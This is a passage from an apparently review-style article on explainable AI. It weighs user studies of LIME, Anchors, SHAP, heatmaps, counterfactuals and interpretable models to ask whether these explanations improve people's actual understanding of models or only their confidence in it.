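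The accuracy results fit Rudin's view for tabular data but not for images. On the heart data, only linear regression differed significantly from the other algorithms. On the scans, the neural network was far more accurate than all the others.

The random forest's high rating is misleading, as Herm and co-authors recognize. The forest had 100 trees, and students didn't see them all. They were probably rating how readable a tree looks, which is little evidence of whether anyone could follow 100 trees to a combined output. The neural network's rating has a similar problem, because students saw no explanation for the network. In a follow-up survey, 98 medical students gave the same kind of network a median rating of 6 when a picture marked the areas of the scan that led to the prediction.

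So although both groups were judging a random forest, Herm and co-authors' students saw some of the trees, while Bell and co-authors' participants saw a ranking of features instead.

The two studies also answer different questions, because a rating doesn't show whether someone could predict an output or notice a mistake. Herm and colleagues expected ratings to be related to understanding and performance but didn't measure either.

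### Teachers who preferred the interpretable models

*Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025) reports a small experiment that measured both opinions and decisions. It compared three models that use a student's past answers to predict which tasks the student can do next. Two were interpretable and gave an explicit estimate of the student's ability in each skill. The third, a neural network, did not. Twelve university teachers used each model in turn to choose tasks for simulated students and to decide when to stop teaching. The only difference on the screen was a graph of the ability estimates, which the neural network's version lacked.

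When a computer made the choices, its simulated students mastered their skills after about 6 tasks with the interpretable models, compared with a median of 14 with the neural network. Teachers rated the interpretable models higher for usability, at about 60 out of 100 compared with about 50 for the neural network, and felt that they understood them better. But the teachers' students learned no faster with the interpretable models. They needed a median of 8 tasks with one interpretable model, and 7 with either the other one or the neural network.

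The teachers may have misread the graphs or trusted them too much. With one of the interpretable models, whose graph tended to overestimate mastery, they stopped too early in 16% of the simulations, compared with 3% for the neural network. Twelve teachers are too few to establish that the graphs did harm. Still, the interpretable models came out ahead in the teachers' opinions but not in the students' progress.

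Additive models, the most prominent recent candidates for combining accuracy with interpretability, have also not yet shown a clear benefit to users. When Bohlen and colleagues had people forecast bike rentals, those who saw the model's curves were off by an average of 109 bikes and those who didn't by 116. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but the study had only 280 participants, and the researchers calculated that they would have needed 1,289 to detect such a small effect reliably.

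The curves can also be misread. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) points out that different sets of curves can describe the same model. For example, adding 10 to every point on the temperature curve and subtracting 10 from every point on the humidity curve would leave every forecast unchanged. Someone who reads the height of a curve as that feature's true contribution would get a different answer from each version.

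### Different forms of interpretable model

If people respond as differently to trees and formulas as Bell and co-authors found, it may be more useful to ask which interpretable form suits a given task. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. To help them, the researchers fitted simpler models to imitate the network and showed people a decision tree, a set of weights, or both.

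For mushrooms, people with the tree in view predicted 78.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 65.6% for people with the weights. For wine, once people had to rely on memory, those who had been given the weights predicted 72.3% correctly, compared with 63.9% for those given the tree. When asked to change one feature of a wine so that the network would classify it differently, people with the weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for people with the tree.

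Rawshan and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the data. The wines' features had roughly straight-line effects, which weights can capture, while the mushrooms' features did not. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. The participants had all passed a comprehension test that excluded another 300 people, so the figures probably overstate how well the general public would do.

The way a model is presented matters even when the model itself is the same. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman presented one model both as a points score and as a list of alternative combinations of conditions. People relied more on the score but made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the score's whole-number points with decimals, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the list.

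## Explanations added to text, table and image classifiers

A large neural network can't be shown on a page as a points score or a list of conditions, as a small model can. Researchers usually leave the network unchanged and add a post-hoc explanation of one prediction, like the SHAP diagrams in the school and housing studies. They can then ask people to predict the model's outputs with and without the explanation. Since the model is the same in both cases, any difference must come from the explanation or from how the test is set up.

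### How LIME scores the features of one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the most common methods, LIME. It relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply in the neighborhood of one case. LIME works with any model, because it only needs to feed the model inputs and record its outputs. For a model that classifies texts, the steps are:

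1. Make many copies of the text, each with some of the words removed at random.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how similar it is to the original text.
4. Fit a small linear model to the outputs, using only a few words as features.

The coefficients of the small linear model are the explanation. In mathematical terms, the last step looks for the linear model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

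Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is one of the copies, f(z) is the black box's output for it, g(z) is the linear model's output, and π(z) is the copy's weight. For images, LIME hides patches of similar pixels instead of removing words. Ribeiro and co-authors illustrate a LIME explanation with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and a headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what they know about the disease.

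An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model gives a movie review containing the words "not" and "bad" a 0.9 probability of being positive. Without "not" the probability is 0.1, without "bad" it is 0.3, and without either word it is 0.5. If all four versions have equal weight, the best linear fit is

g = 0.25 + 0.3 × (1 if "not" is present) + 0.1 × (1 if "bad" is present)

Both words get positive scores, although either word on its own makes the model's output more negative. A reader who applied these scores to a review that said "not good" would expect "not" to make the output more positive.

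### How an Anchor rule differs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, point out this weakness of their earlier method. LIME doesn't tell people how far from the original case its scores still hold. Their alternative, Anchors, explains a prediction with an if-then rule. For the review above, the rule would be that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model's output is positive. A set of conditions A counts as an anchor if the output almost always stays the same when the conditions hold and everything else varies:

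P(f(z) = f(x), given that A holds for z) ≥ 0.95

Here x is the original case and z is a random variation of it. The algorithm starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and estimates how reliable each candidate rule is by running the model on samples. It chooses the rule that applies to the most cases among those that are reliable enough.

For the first lender's applicant, who has an income of 50,000 and one missed payment, a feature attribution would give income a positive score and the missed payment a negative one. An anchor might instead be the rule "if income is at least 50,000 and no more than two payments were missed, approve". People can use this rule without adding up scores, but it doesn't cover an applicant who earns 45,000.

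Anchors can also become so specific that they are nearly useless. In an example from Ribeiro and co-authors, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his details would have reversed the prediction, so the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age group, race, occupation and country.

In the same paper, they tested both methods on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted a model's outputs for new cases, answering "I don't know" unless they were very confident. On the income data, after one explanation, students with an anchor made predictions for 43% of the cases and got all of them right. Students with a LIME explanation made predictions for 89% and got 68% of those right. The anchor group took 13 seconds per prediction, compared with 28.5 for the LIME group.

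These figures show that students knew when an anchor applied, but not that anchors let them predict more of the model's behavior. If unanswered questions count as failures, students correctly predicted about 43% of the outputs with an anchor, 61% with LIME, and 44% with no explanation. An explanation's score therefore depends on whether people are allowed to skip the cases it doesn't cover.

### Five explanations, before and after

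Hase and Bansal made people answer every question, partly so that their test wouldn't favor explanations that cover only a few cases. They used two neural networks. One classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from tabular data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME and Anchors, they tested three other kinds of explanation:

- Prototype: the stored training example most similar to the new case, with scores for the features that make them similar. This requires a different neural network, which classifies cases by comparing them with stored examples.
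- Decision boundary: a series of small edits that turns the case into one with the opposite output.
- Composite: a combination of the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with new data and a new method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 answers.

In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then reviewed the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. The new cases never came with explanations, which could have revealed the answers. The LIME display, for example, included the linear model's estimate of the output.

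In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's output for an edited version of a case, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The explanation could stay on the screen in this test because it was about the original case rather than the edited one. Half of the edits changed the output, so students who always repeated the original output would do no better than guessing.

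Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for text and 71% for tabular data. The table shows the change in accuracy afterwards, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The text and tabular columns combine both kinds of test, and the test columns combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular data | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
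|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes are statistically significant: LIME's on tabular data (p = 0.014) and Prototype's in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032). If none of the explanations had any effect, about one of twenty comparisons would still reach significance by chance. But each combination of data and method had only about four tests, so the intervals are wide. Most include both a gain of ten points and no gain, so Hase and Bansal advise caution.

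The forward test also required students to make predictions without looking back at the explained cases, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. This may be why Prototype explanations seemed to help only in the counterfactual test.

An accurate explanation can fail to help people predict how a model will respond to an edited input, as one of the movie reviews shows. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the edited version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the output changed to negative. The anchor for the original output was the single word "bittersweet", which gave students no information about a review without that word. LIME gave five words tiny scores and attributed nearly all of the output to its constant, so it gave no sign that these edits would matter.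 After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 answers right.

### Ratings and usefulness

Students rated the explanations from 1 to 7. LIME and the composite got the highest average ratings for both kinds of data, but the composite did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

The finding that ratings didn't predict usefulness comes from the counterfactual test, where Hase and Bansal compared each rating with whether the same student then predicted the model's output correctly. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tabular data, so a weak relationship is still possible.

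*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. It found that explanations improved how well people felt they understood a model, but had mixed effects on how well they did in objective tests, such as predicting the model's output.

### Editing hotel reviews

Sixteen examples may be too few to learn how a model behaves, with or without explanations. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore let people experiment with the model in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. They used two models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. A linear model, which gave every word a coefficient, was right 88% of the time, and BERT, a neural network for text, was right 90% of the time.

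For each review, participants first guessed the model's output. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident in its output, without changing what the review said about the stay. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but they couldn't add a complaint about the staff. The model's output and confidence updated as they typed. During training, most groups saw highlights on the words that an explanation method rated as important. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews. The 173 participants each worked through 20 training and 10 test reviews, and tried about 225 different versions of them on average.

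| Model | Highlights during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Confidence reduced in training (points) | Confidence reduced in test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear | Its own coefficients | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT | Coefficients of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
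| BERT | The same, plus lists of key words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. People who saw the linear model's coefficients were right only 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Linear models are among the most interpretable kinds of model, and participants had seen this one's true coefficients, not an approximation. But the model adds up a coefficient for every word in a review, and people always had to guess before any highlights appeared. Ribeiro and co-authors had warned in their paper on LIME that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if they can inspect every weight.

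Arora and colleagues introduced the editing task because people may learn that certain words matter without knowing how all the words combine. With the linear model, people who saw coefficients during training reduced the model's confidence by more than twice as much while the highlights were visible. In the test, the advantage shrank to about 3 points. The researchers call this significant at the 5% level in their text, but in their table it is significant only at the 10% level, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0. This is weak evidence of lasting understanding.

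With BERT, the two standard local explanation methods, LIME and integrated gradients, had no clear benefit in the test. Integrated gradients scores each word by adding up how the output responds as the input changes gradually from a neutral starting point to the actual text. People paid attention to the LIME highlights, and about half of the words they replaced were among the top fifth of highlighted words. But those edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words that the other methods highlighted.

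An explanation of BERT's overall behavior helped most. The researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT's outputs on 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88% of them. One group saw the linear model's coefficients as highlights, along with the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each class. In the test, this group lowered BERT's confidence by 14 points more than people without explanations did (interval 9 to 20), and reversed its output for 32% of the reviews, compared with 12% for people without explanations.

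Rudin objects to explaining one model with another because the second model may give reasons the first doesn't use. The edits provide a check on this, since inserting or deleting a word can lower BERT's confidence only if BERT responds to that word. At least some of the associations in the imitation therefore also held for BERT.

The same group guessed BERT's outputs no better than people who had seen no explanation. Someone can know twenty words that make the model more likely to classify a review as fake and still not know how it will classify a review that also contains words with the opposite effect. Good editing doesn't prove that people understood individual predictions either, because a word from the list may work on almost any review. About 18% of the insertions in the test included such a word.

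### Where attribution maps help with images

For images, a feature attribution is usually a heatmap highlighting the parts of the picture that contributed most to the output. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested six methods of making these heatmaps on three problems in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk and, after screening, analyzed data from 240 to 242 of them per problem.

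Each person studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images, and repeated this twice with other images. The heatmaps appeared only on the images people studied. During each test, people could look back at the last five examples, which avoided the memory problem in Hase and Bansal's forward test. Colin and co-authors also assigned different people to work with and without explanations. Hase and Bansal's students had predicted the same outputs first without and then with explanations, so practice could have improved their second attempt.

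Another group saw heatmaps that were unrelated to the model and just marked parts of the image that stand out to the eye. If real heatmaps helped only by making people look more carefully, these should have helped too.

The table shows the percentage of outputs people predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no heatmap.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
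|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Unrelated to the model | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Saliency | 66 | 85* | 60 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 83* | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74* | 85* | 56 |
| Grad-CAM | 82* | 83 | 54 |
| Occlusion | 75* | 83 | 55 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 80 | 57 |

The model for huskies and wolves classified the animals by their background, such as snow or grass, because the researchers had trained it on biased images. Heatmaps revealed this by marking the background, and Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy by 20 points. This is one of the clearest benefits of a post-hoc explanation in any of these experiments, and it concerns a rule that is easy to state once someone has noticed it.

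The leaves came from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape, so people had to look at details such as veins and edges. Three methods helped significantly. Saliency, one of the least useful methods for telling huskies from wolves, helped as much as any other method here. Colin and co-authors suggest that some methods suit coarse features, like a background, and others suit fine ones, like veins.

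No method helped with a model that often confused red foxes with kit foxes. Neither the faithfulness of the heatmaps, meaning how much the marked pixels influenced the output, nor their complexity explained the failure. The heatmaps for this model were no less faithful, and for the other two problems the methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful to people.

They favor the explanation that a heatmap shows where the model's evidence is but not what it consists of. If the map marks a fox's ear, people still don't know whether the model responds to the ear's shape, size or color. This matters less when the marked regions look very different, as snow and grass do. Consistent with this, heatmaps helped less when the regions they marked in the two classes looked more alike. But the researchers tested only three problems, which also differed in ways other than how similar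 the regions looked.

### Knowing the answer and predicting the model

A person can predict a good classifier's outputs without understanding the classifier. Suppose a model names the right bird in 90% of photographs. A birdwatcher who ignores the model and names every bird correctly will match its output 90% of the time, and will seem to understand it. Similarly, an explanation that teaches people about birds can help them predict the model's outputs without helping them understand the model.

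Hase and Bansal dealt with this by including as many wrong outputs as right ones. Colin and co-authors did the same, but they didn't expect online workers to know botany, so they didn't explicitly control for prior knowledge with the leaves. Participants could still have learned some botany from the heatmaps, so part of the gain for leaves may come from knowing more about leaves. Arora and colleagues instead chose a task that people are bad at, spotting fake hotel reviews, where earlier research had put human accuracy at only about 60%.

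Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, distinguished the two kinds of success in a small study of bird recognition. They built a classifier that divides a bird into parts, calculates evidence from each part and each pair of parts separately, and adds up the results. In earlier models of this type, information from the whole image could leak into the score for a single part. When they covered a part's pixels, those models still assigned it most of its original evidence.

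Thirty-three people used explanations from the new classifier and from three other methods. In each trial they saw a photograph and four explanations, one for each of four possible species, without the species' names. They chose the explanation they thought belonged to the true species. The researchers scored each choice twice, against the true species and against the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

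| Method | Chose the true species | Matched the model | Matched the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New part-based classifier | 43% | 52% | 46% |
| ProtoViT | 39% | 46% | 39% |
| Grad-CAM | 40% | 38% | 28% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25% | 33% | 37% |

The last column, which follows from the paper's other percentages, is the most informative. The models were wrong in about half of the trials, so someone who always identified the bird correctly would have matched the new classifier's choice about half of the time, almost the same as the 52% in the table. That person would never have matched the classifier when it was wrong, but the participants did in 46% of those trials, compared with the 25% expected from choosing randomly among four options. They must have been responding to something in the explanations other than the bird's true identity.

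Participants could have predicted the model's choice without understanding the reasons for it. The explanations were on the screen when people chose, so the one for the model's top choice may have looked the most convincing. Hase and Bansal designed their tests to avoid this kind of giveaway. The instructions also asked for the true species, so a participant who saw what the model would choose but picked another bird because they thought the model was wrong would have counted as failing to predict its choice.

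The study was a pilot with 99 answers per method, and the researchers report no significance test for how often the answers matched the model's prediction. The new classifier's lead in how often the answers matched the true species was significant only over PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02).

In a separate task, participants saw one explanation and judged whether the model's hidden prediction was correct. Averaged over right and wrong predictions, they succeeded 53% of the time with the new classifier and 65% with Grad-CAM, compared with 50% for guessing. The new classifier therefore wasn't the best method for noticing the model's mistakes, although it had scored highest for anticipating the model's choices. Similarly, people who could simulate the two-feature apartment model were no better at correcting its price for an apartment with three bathrooms.

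## Explanations that are easy to read and easy to misread

People can find an explanation easy to follow and still draw a false conclusion from it. Suppose the first lender refuses someone with an income of 20,000 and one missed payment, whose score is 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 1. The lender explains that the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment. This is correct, because the score would have been 4. The applicant may conclude that the missed payment was the main reason for the refusal. But the lender's average applicant, who earns 40,000 and scores 5, has also missed one payment. The four-point difference between their scores comes entirely from income, which the explanation doesn't mention.

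Researchers call this kind of explanation a counterfactual. It describes a change to the case that would have reversed the output. The applicant found it easy to read, but not easy to understand in the way the textbook claim requires.

### Statements that an explanation can't settle

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They distinguish explicated information, which an explanation provides, from unspecified information, which readers may think they can get from it but can't. Their participants were 200 people in the UK, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models used measurements such as glucose, body mass index (BMI) and age to predict whether a person had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. About half the participants worked with a logistic regression that used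 seven features, and the rest with a decision tree that used three.

The researchers chose these models because they could check every explanation against the model itself. All the explanations were accurate, so any misunderstanding had another cause.

Each person saw four kinds of explanation in random order, each for a different disease and patient:

- Feature importance: a bar chart of how much each feature matters to the model as a whole.
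- Decision surface: a chart of how one patient's prediction would change if two features varied and the others stayed the same.
- Counterfactual: a sentence telling the patient, for example, that a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30 would have meant a low-risk prediction.
- Model architecture: the model itself, as a formula with a table of coefficients or as a tree diagram.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One was about information stated in the explanation and was either true or false. The other was about information the explanation did not specify, so the right answer was always "cannot infer".

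With the counterfactual, some people read the statement that a BMI of 30 would have been enough for a low-risk prediction even with the same glucose level. That is false because a counterfactual gives the smallest change that reverses the prediction, and this one included both features. The other statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features in the patient's result. Nobody can infer that from the counterfactual, for the same reason that the refused applicant couldn't tell how much income mattered.

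The feature importance explanation showed that one statement was true: the model used all seven features and relied most on glucose. It did not show whether another was true, that raising BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars show how much a feature matters but not in which direction. A feature that lowers the risk can have as long a bar as one that raises it.

### Better understood, but no less over-read

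The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, on a seven-point scale, how much easier people found each explanation than the model architecture. The approximate figures follow from the paper's regression results.

| Explanation | Explicated information | Unspecified information | Rated ease, compared with model architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% | +2.3 |
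| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% | +1.8 |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | +1.4 |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% | – |

People did worst on explicated information when they had the model itself, which they also found the hardest to understand. Both models were of a type that researchers usually call interpretable, and participants could see all the details. Yet they were right only half of the time, no better than guessing between "true" and "false".

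Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the more comprehensible explanations were also the more misleading ones. People recognized the limits of counterfactuals significantly more often than those of the other three explanations. But they over-read the decision surface and feature importance only slightly more than the model architecture, and those differences could be due to chance. Finding an explanation hard to understand did not reliably keep people from reading too much into it.

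The best evidence for the conclusion is the comparison between the decision surface and the counterfactual, because both came with the same unspecified statement about BMI and glucose. People wrongly accepted or rejected the statement more often with the decision surface (p < 0.001). The researchers had randomly picked that chart's two features from those the model used, so a feature's appearance there did not indicate its importance. A counterfactual at least names features that would have changed the result if their values had been different.

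Confusion could explain some of this difference. "Cannot infer" is the right answer when an explanation doesn't contain the information needed, but people may also choose it because they don't understand the explanation. If counterfactuals confused more people, those people would have scored better on unspecified information without realizing what was missing. Participants with low confidence chose "cannot infer" slightly more often than average (1.95 versus 1.88 times in eight questions). The small size of that gap is reassuring, but the comparison is between groups of participants and doesn't show whether counterfactuals caused more confusion than other explanations.

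Some of the apparent over-reading may also have been common sense. Many people already know that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, and could have answered "true" without relying on the bar chart.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 72 for explicated information and 67 for unspecified information. For explicated information, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, whichever explanation they had. For unspecified information, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". This difference was significant for feature importance and the model architecture, but not for the decision surface or the counterfactual. People who admit that they can't tell may also hesitate to call themselves confident, even when "cannot infer" is the correct answer.

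### How people fill the gaps

To find out how these mistakes arise, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (*Explanation Navigator*, 2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. A neural network had scored an application for a higher credit card limit, and the participants examined three explanations of the score: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change as each feature varied.

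The nine participants generally read correctly what each explanation contained. When the interviewer asked about something an explanation didn't contain, they rarely said so and instead made an assumption that gave them an answer. Seven assumed the features in the counterfactual were the most important. All nine judged importance from the shape of the curves, although a steep curve shows that changing a feature would change the prediction, not how much the feature's current value contributed to it.

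Four people assumed that a feature's SHAP value showed which way to change it. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values and should go up. That reasoning fails for an applicant whose three missed payments took nine points off the loan score, because missing more payments would probably lower the score further.

Seeing all three explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes. One person wrongly ranked the features by their curves, saw that the SHAP values gave a similar ranking, and took this as proof that curves show importance.

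The researchers then tested a chatbot on 316 people online. One version told users when their explanation couldn't answer their question, and why. A second version also gave them an explanation that could. Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot, and the right answer to six was "cannot tell". Among people shown SHAP values, those who had used no chatbot got about 37% of these six right, compared with 50% for those who had used the first version and 73% for the second. (These figures are calculated from other percentages in the paper.) Correct answers to the other four questions also rose, from 68% to about 80% with either version, so people hadn't just learned to say "cannot tell".

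This shows that people can learn the limits of an explanation, at least for mistakes the designers expect. The researchers had based the chatbot's warnings partly on misreadings from their interviews, and the test covered the same kinds of question.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overestimate how well they understand things much more ordinary than neural networks. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper, describes their method. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had to explain.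 People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One likely cause is that people who can name the parts of a device think they know how the parts work together. Another may be that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing its mechanism, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a loan applicant who agrees that they "understand the algorithm" might mean only that they know how to get a loan.

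Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion among people using SHAP. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, each with a default risk predicted by a random forest of 100 trees. Red or blue shading showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. They could load other requests or invent one to see what the model would predict.

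Forty people took part by video call with a moderator and 107 worked alone online. They rated their understanding of the model on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features and 7 meant also knowing the effects of particular values and how features interact.

| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
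| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its outputs in eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations significantly raised the online group's ratings, but both groups' ratings had fallen significantly by the end. On average, people answered only 2.85 of the eight questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing.

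The moderated group's ratings fell once they had to explain something, much like those of Rozenblit and Keil's participants. The online group's ratings fell only after they saw how badly they had done, which shows that they had expected to do better. They had spent less time writing, about seven minutes compared with the moderated group's eleven, and may not have tried hard enough to discover the gaps in their knowledge. Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so we can't tell from this study how much of the overconfidence came from SHAP. The online group had already rated itself at 4.33 before seeing any explanations.

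The study also tested how well people understood the model as a whole, although the explanations covered only single predictions. Chromik and colleagues report that people understood the reasons given for individual requests but struggled to judge how far those reasons applied to other requests. In the sessions where people thought aloud, some built rules from a few striking cases and missed the influence of other features. A borrower who only wants to know about their own loan could avoid these mistakes, as long as they don't use the explanation to advise someone else.

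### A points table, a chart and two counterfactuals

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, compared people's ratings and test results for a transparent model and for post-hoc explanations of a black box. Four hundred French adults imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A quarter of them received no explanation. The others each saw one of the following:

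- A points table from a logistic regression, which gave the applicant 201 points when they needed more than 210.
- A chart of Shapley values for a neural network, with green bars for features that had helped the application and red bars for those that had hurt it.
- Two counterfactuals for the same network: the bank would have approved a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, or one lasting less than 12 months.

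The two models were about equally accurate, and John-Mathews chose an applicant for whom both gave the same feature attribution. Participants rated themselves from 1 to 7 on three abilities, then answered two test questions on each.

| Measure | No explanation | Points table | Shapley chart | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood the algorithm (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
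| Knew whether features had helped or hurt (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Felt able to improve the application (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Knew which changes would help (0–2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Felt able to predict other decisions (1–7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Predicted the effect of other changes (0–2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

John-Mathews concludes that people can rate post-hoc explanations much like a transparent model, even though the explanations help them much less when they have to use them. The results for improving the application fit this conclusion best. People felt as able to improve it with the counterfactuals as with the points table, but did worse on the test. With the Shapley chart, they felt more capable than people who had no explanation, but did hardly any better.

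People felt they understood the algorithm best with the transparent model's points table, but with the Shapley chart they were better at identifying which features had helped or hurt. The chart's colors showed this directly. With the table, people had to notice that their installment rate earned 36 points and compare this with what other rates would have earned.

The contradiction was sharpest for counterfactuals. People who saw them felt better able to predict other decisions than people who had no explanation, but were significantly worse at it (p = 0.02 for both differences). John-Mathews suggests that these explanations drew attention to the loan's size and length and away from everything else.

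The tests favored the points table, however. One question asked what would happen if the applicant had life insurance instead of a car. The table lists 37 points for life insurance and 38 for a car, so people could look up the answer. The counterfactuals don't mention either, and the chart covers only the applicant's actual situation. People without the table could sensibly answer "I don't know", but that didn't count as correct. Low scores on this question therefore show that the post-hoc explanations contained less information, not that people misunderstood them. Still, people felt more able to predict other decisions even though they had gained little or no information that would help them do so.

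### When ratings can be trusted

Ratings sometimes agree with objective measures. The business students who used decision tables preferred them and did best with them, and ratings of difficulty followed response times in the alien experiments. In the disease study, people's ratings ranked the four explanations in the same order as their scores on explicated information did. The ratings did not match their scores on unspecified information, a mismatch that a test with only answerable questions would have missed.

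In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of an explanation may affect whether ratings are informative. Two hundred people predicted how a simulated AI would classify unlabeled curves. Its decision depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap was supposed to mark that stretch. One group saw a correctly placed heatmap, while the others saw one shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked area was correct.

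With fully correct heatmaps, people correctly predicted 69% of the AI's decisions, and those who rated the explanations higher tended to predict better. Across the five rating questions, the correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. People whose heatmaps were 55% correct predicted only 53% of the decisions correctly, barely better than chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Users of a post-hoc explanation usually can't check whether it is correct, so they can't know whether to trust their sense of understanding.

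*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes a similar split in earlier research on counterfactuals, which people consistently rate as helpful even though several studies failed to confirm that they improve objective understanding.

Asking people whether they understand a prediction therefore isn't enough to confirm the textbook claim. If John-Mathews had collected only ratings, the counterfactuals would have appeared to help people predict other decisions. To show that people understand the prediction, researchers also need to ask questions with right answers, including some that people can't answer from the explanation.

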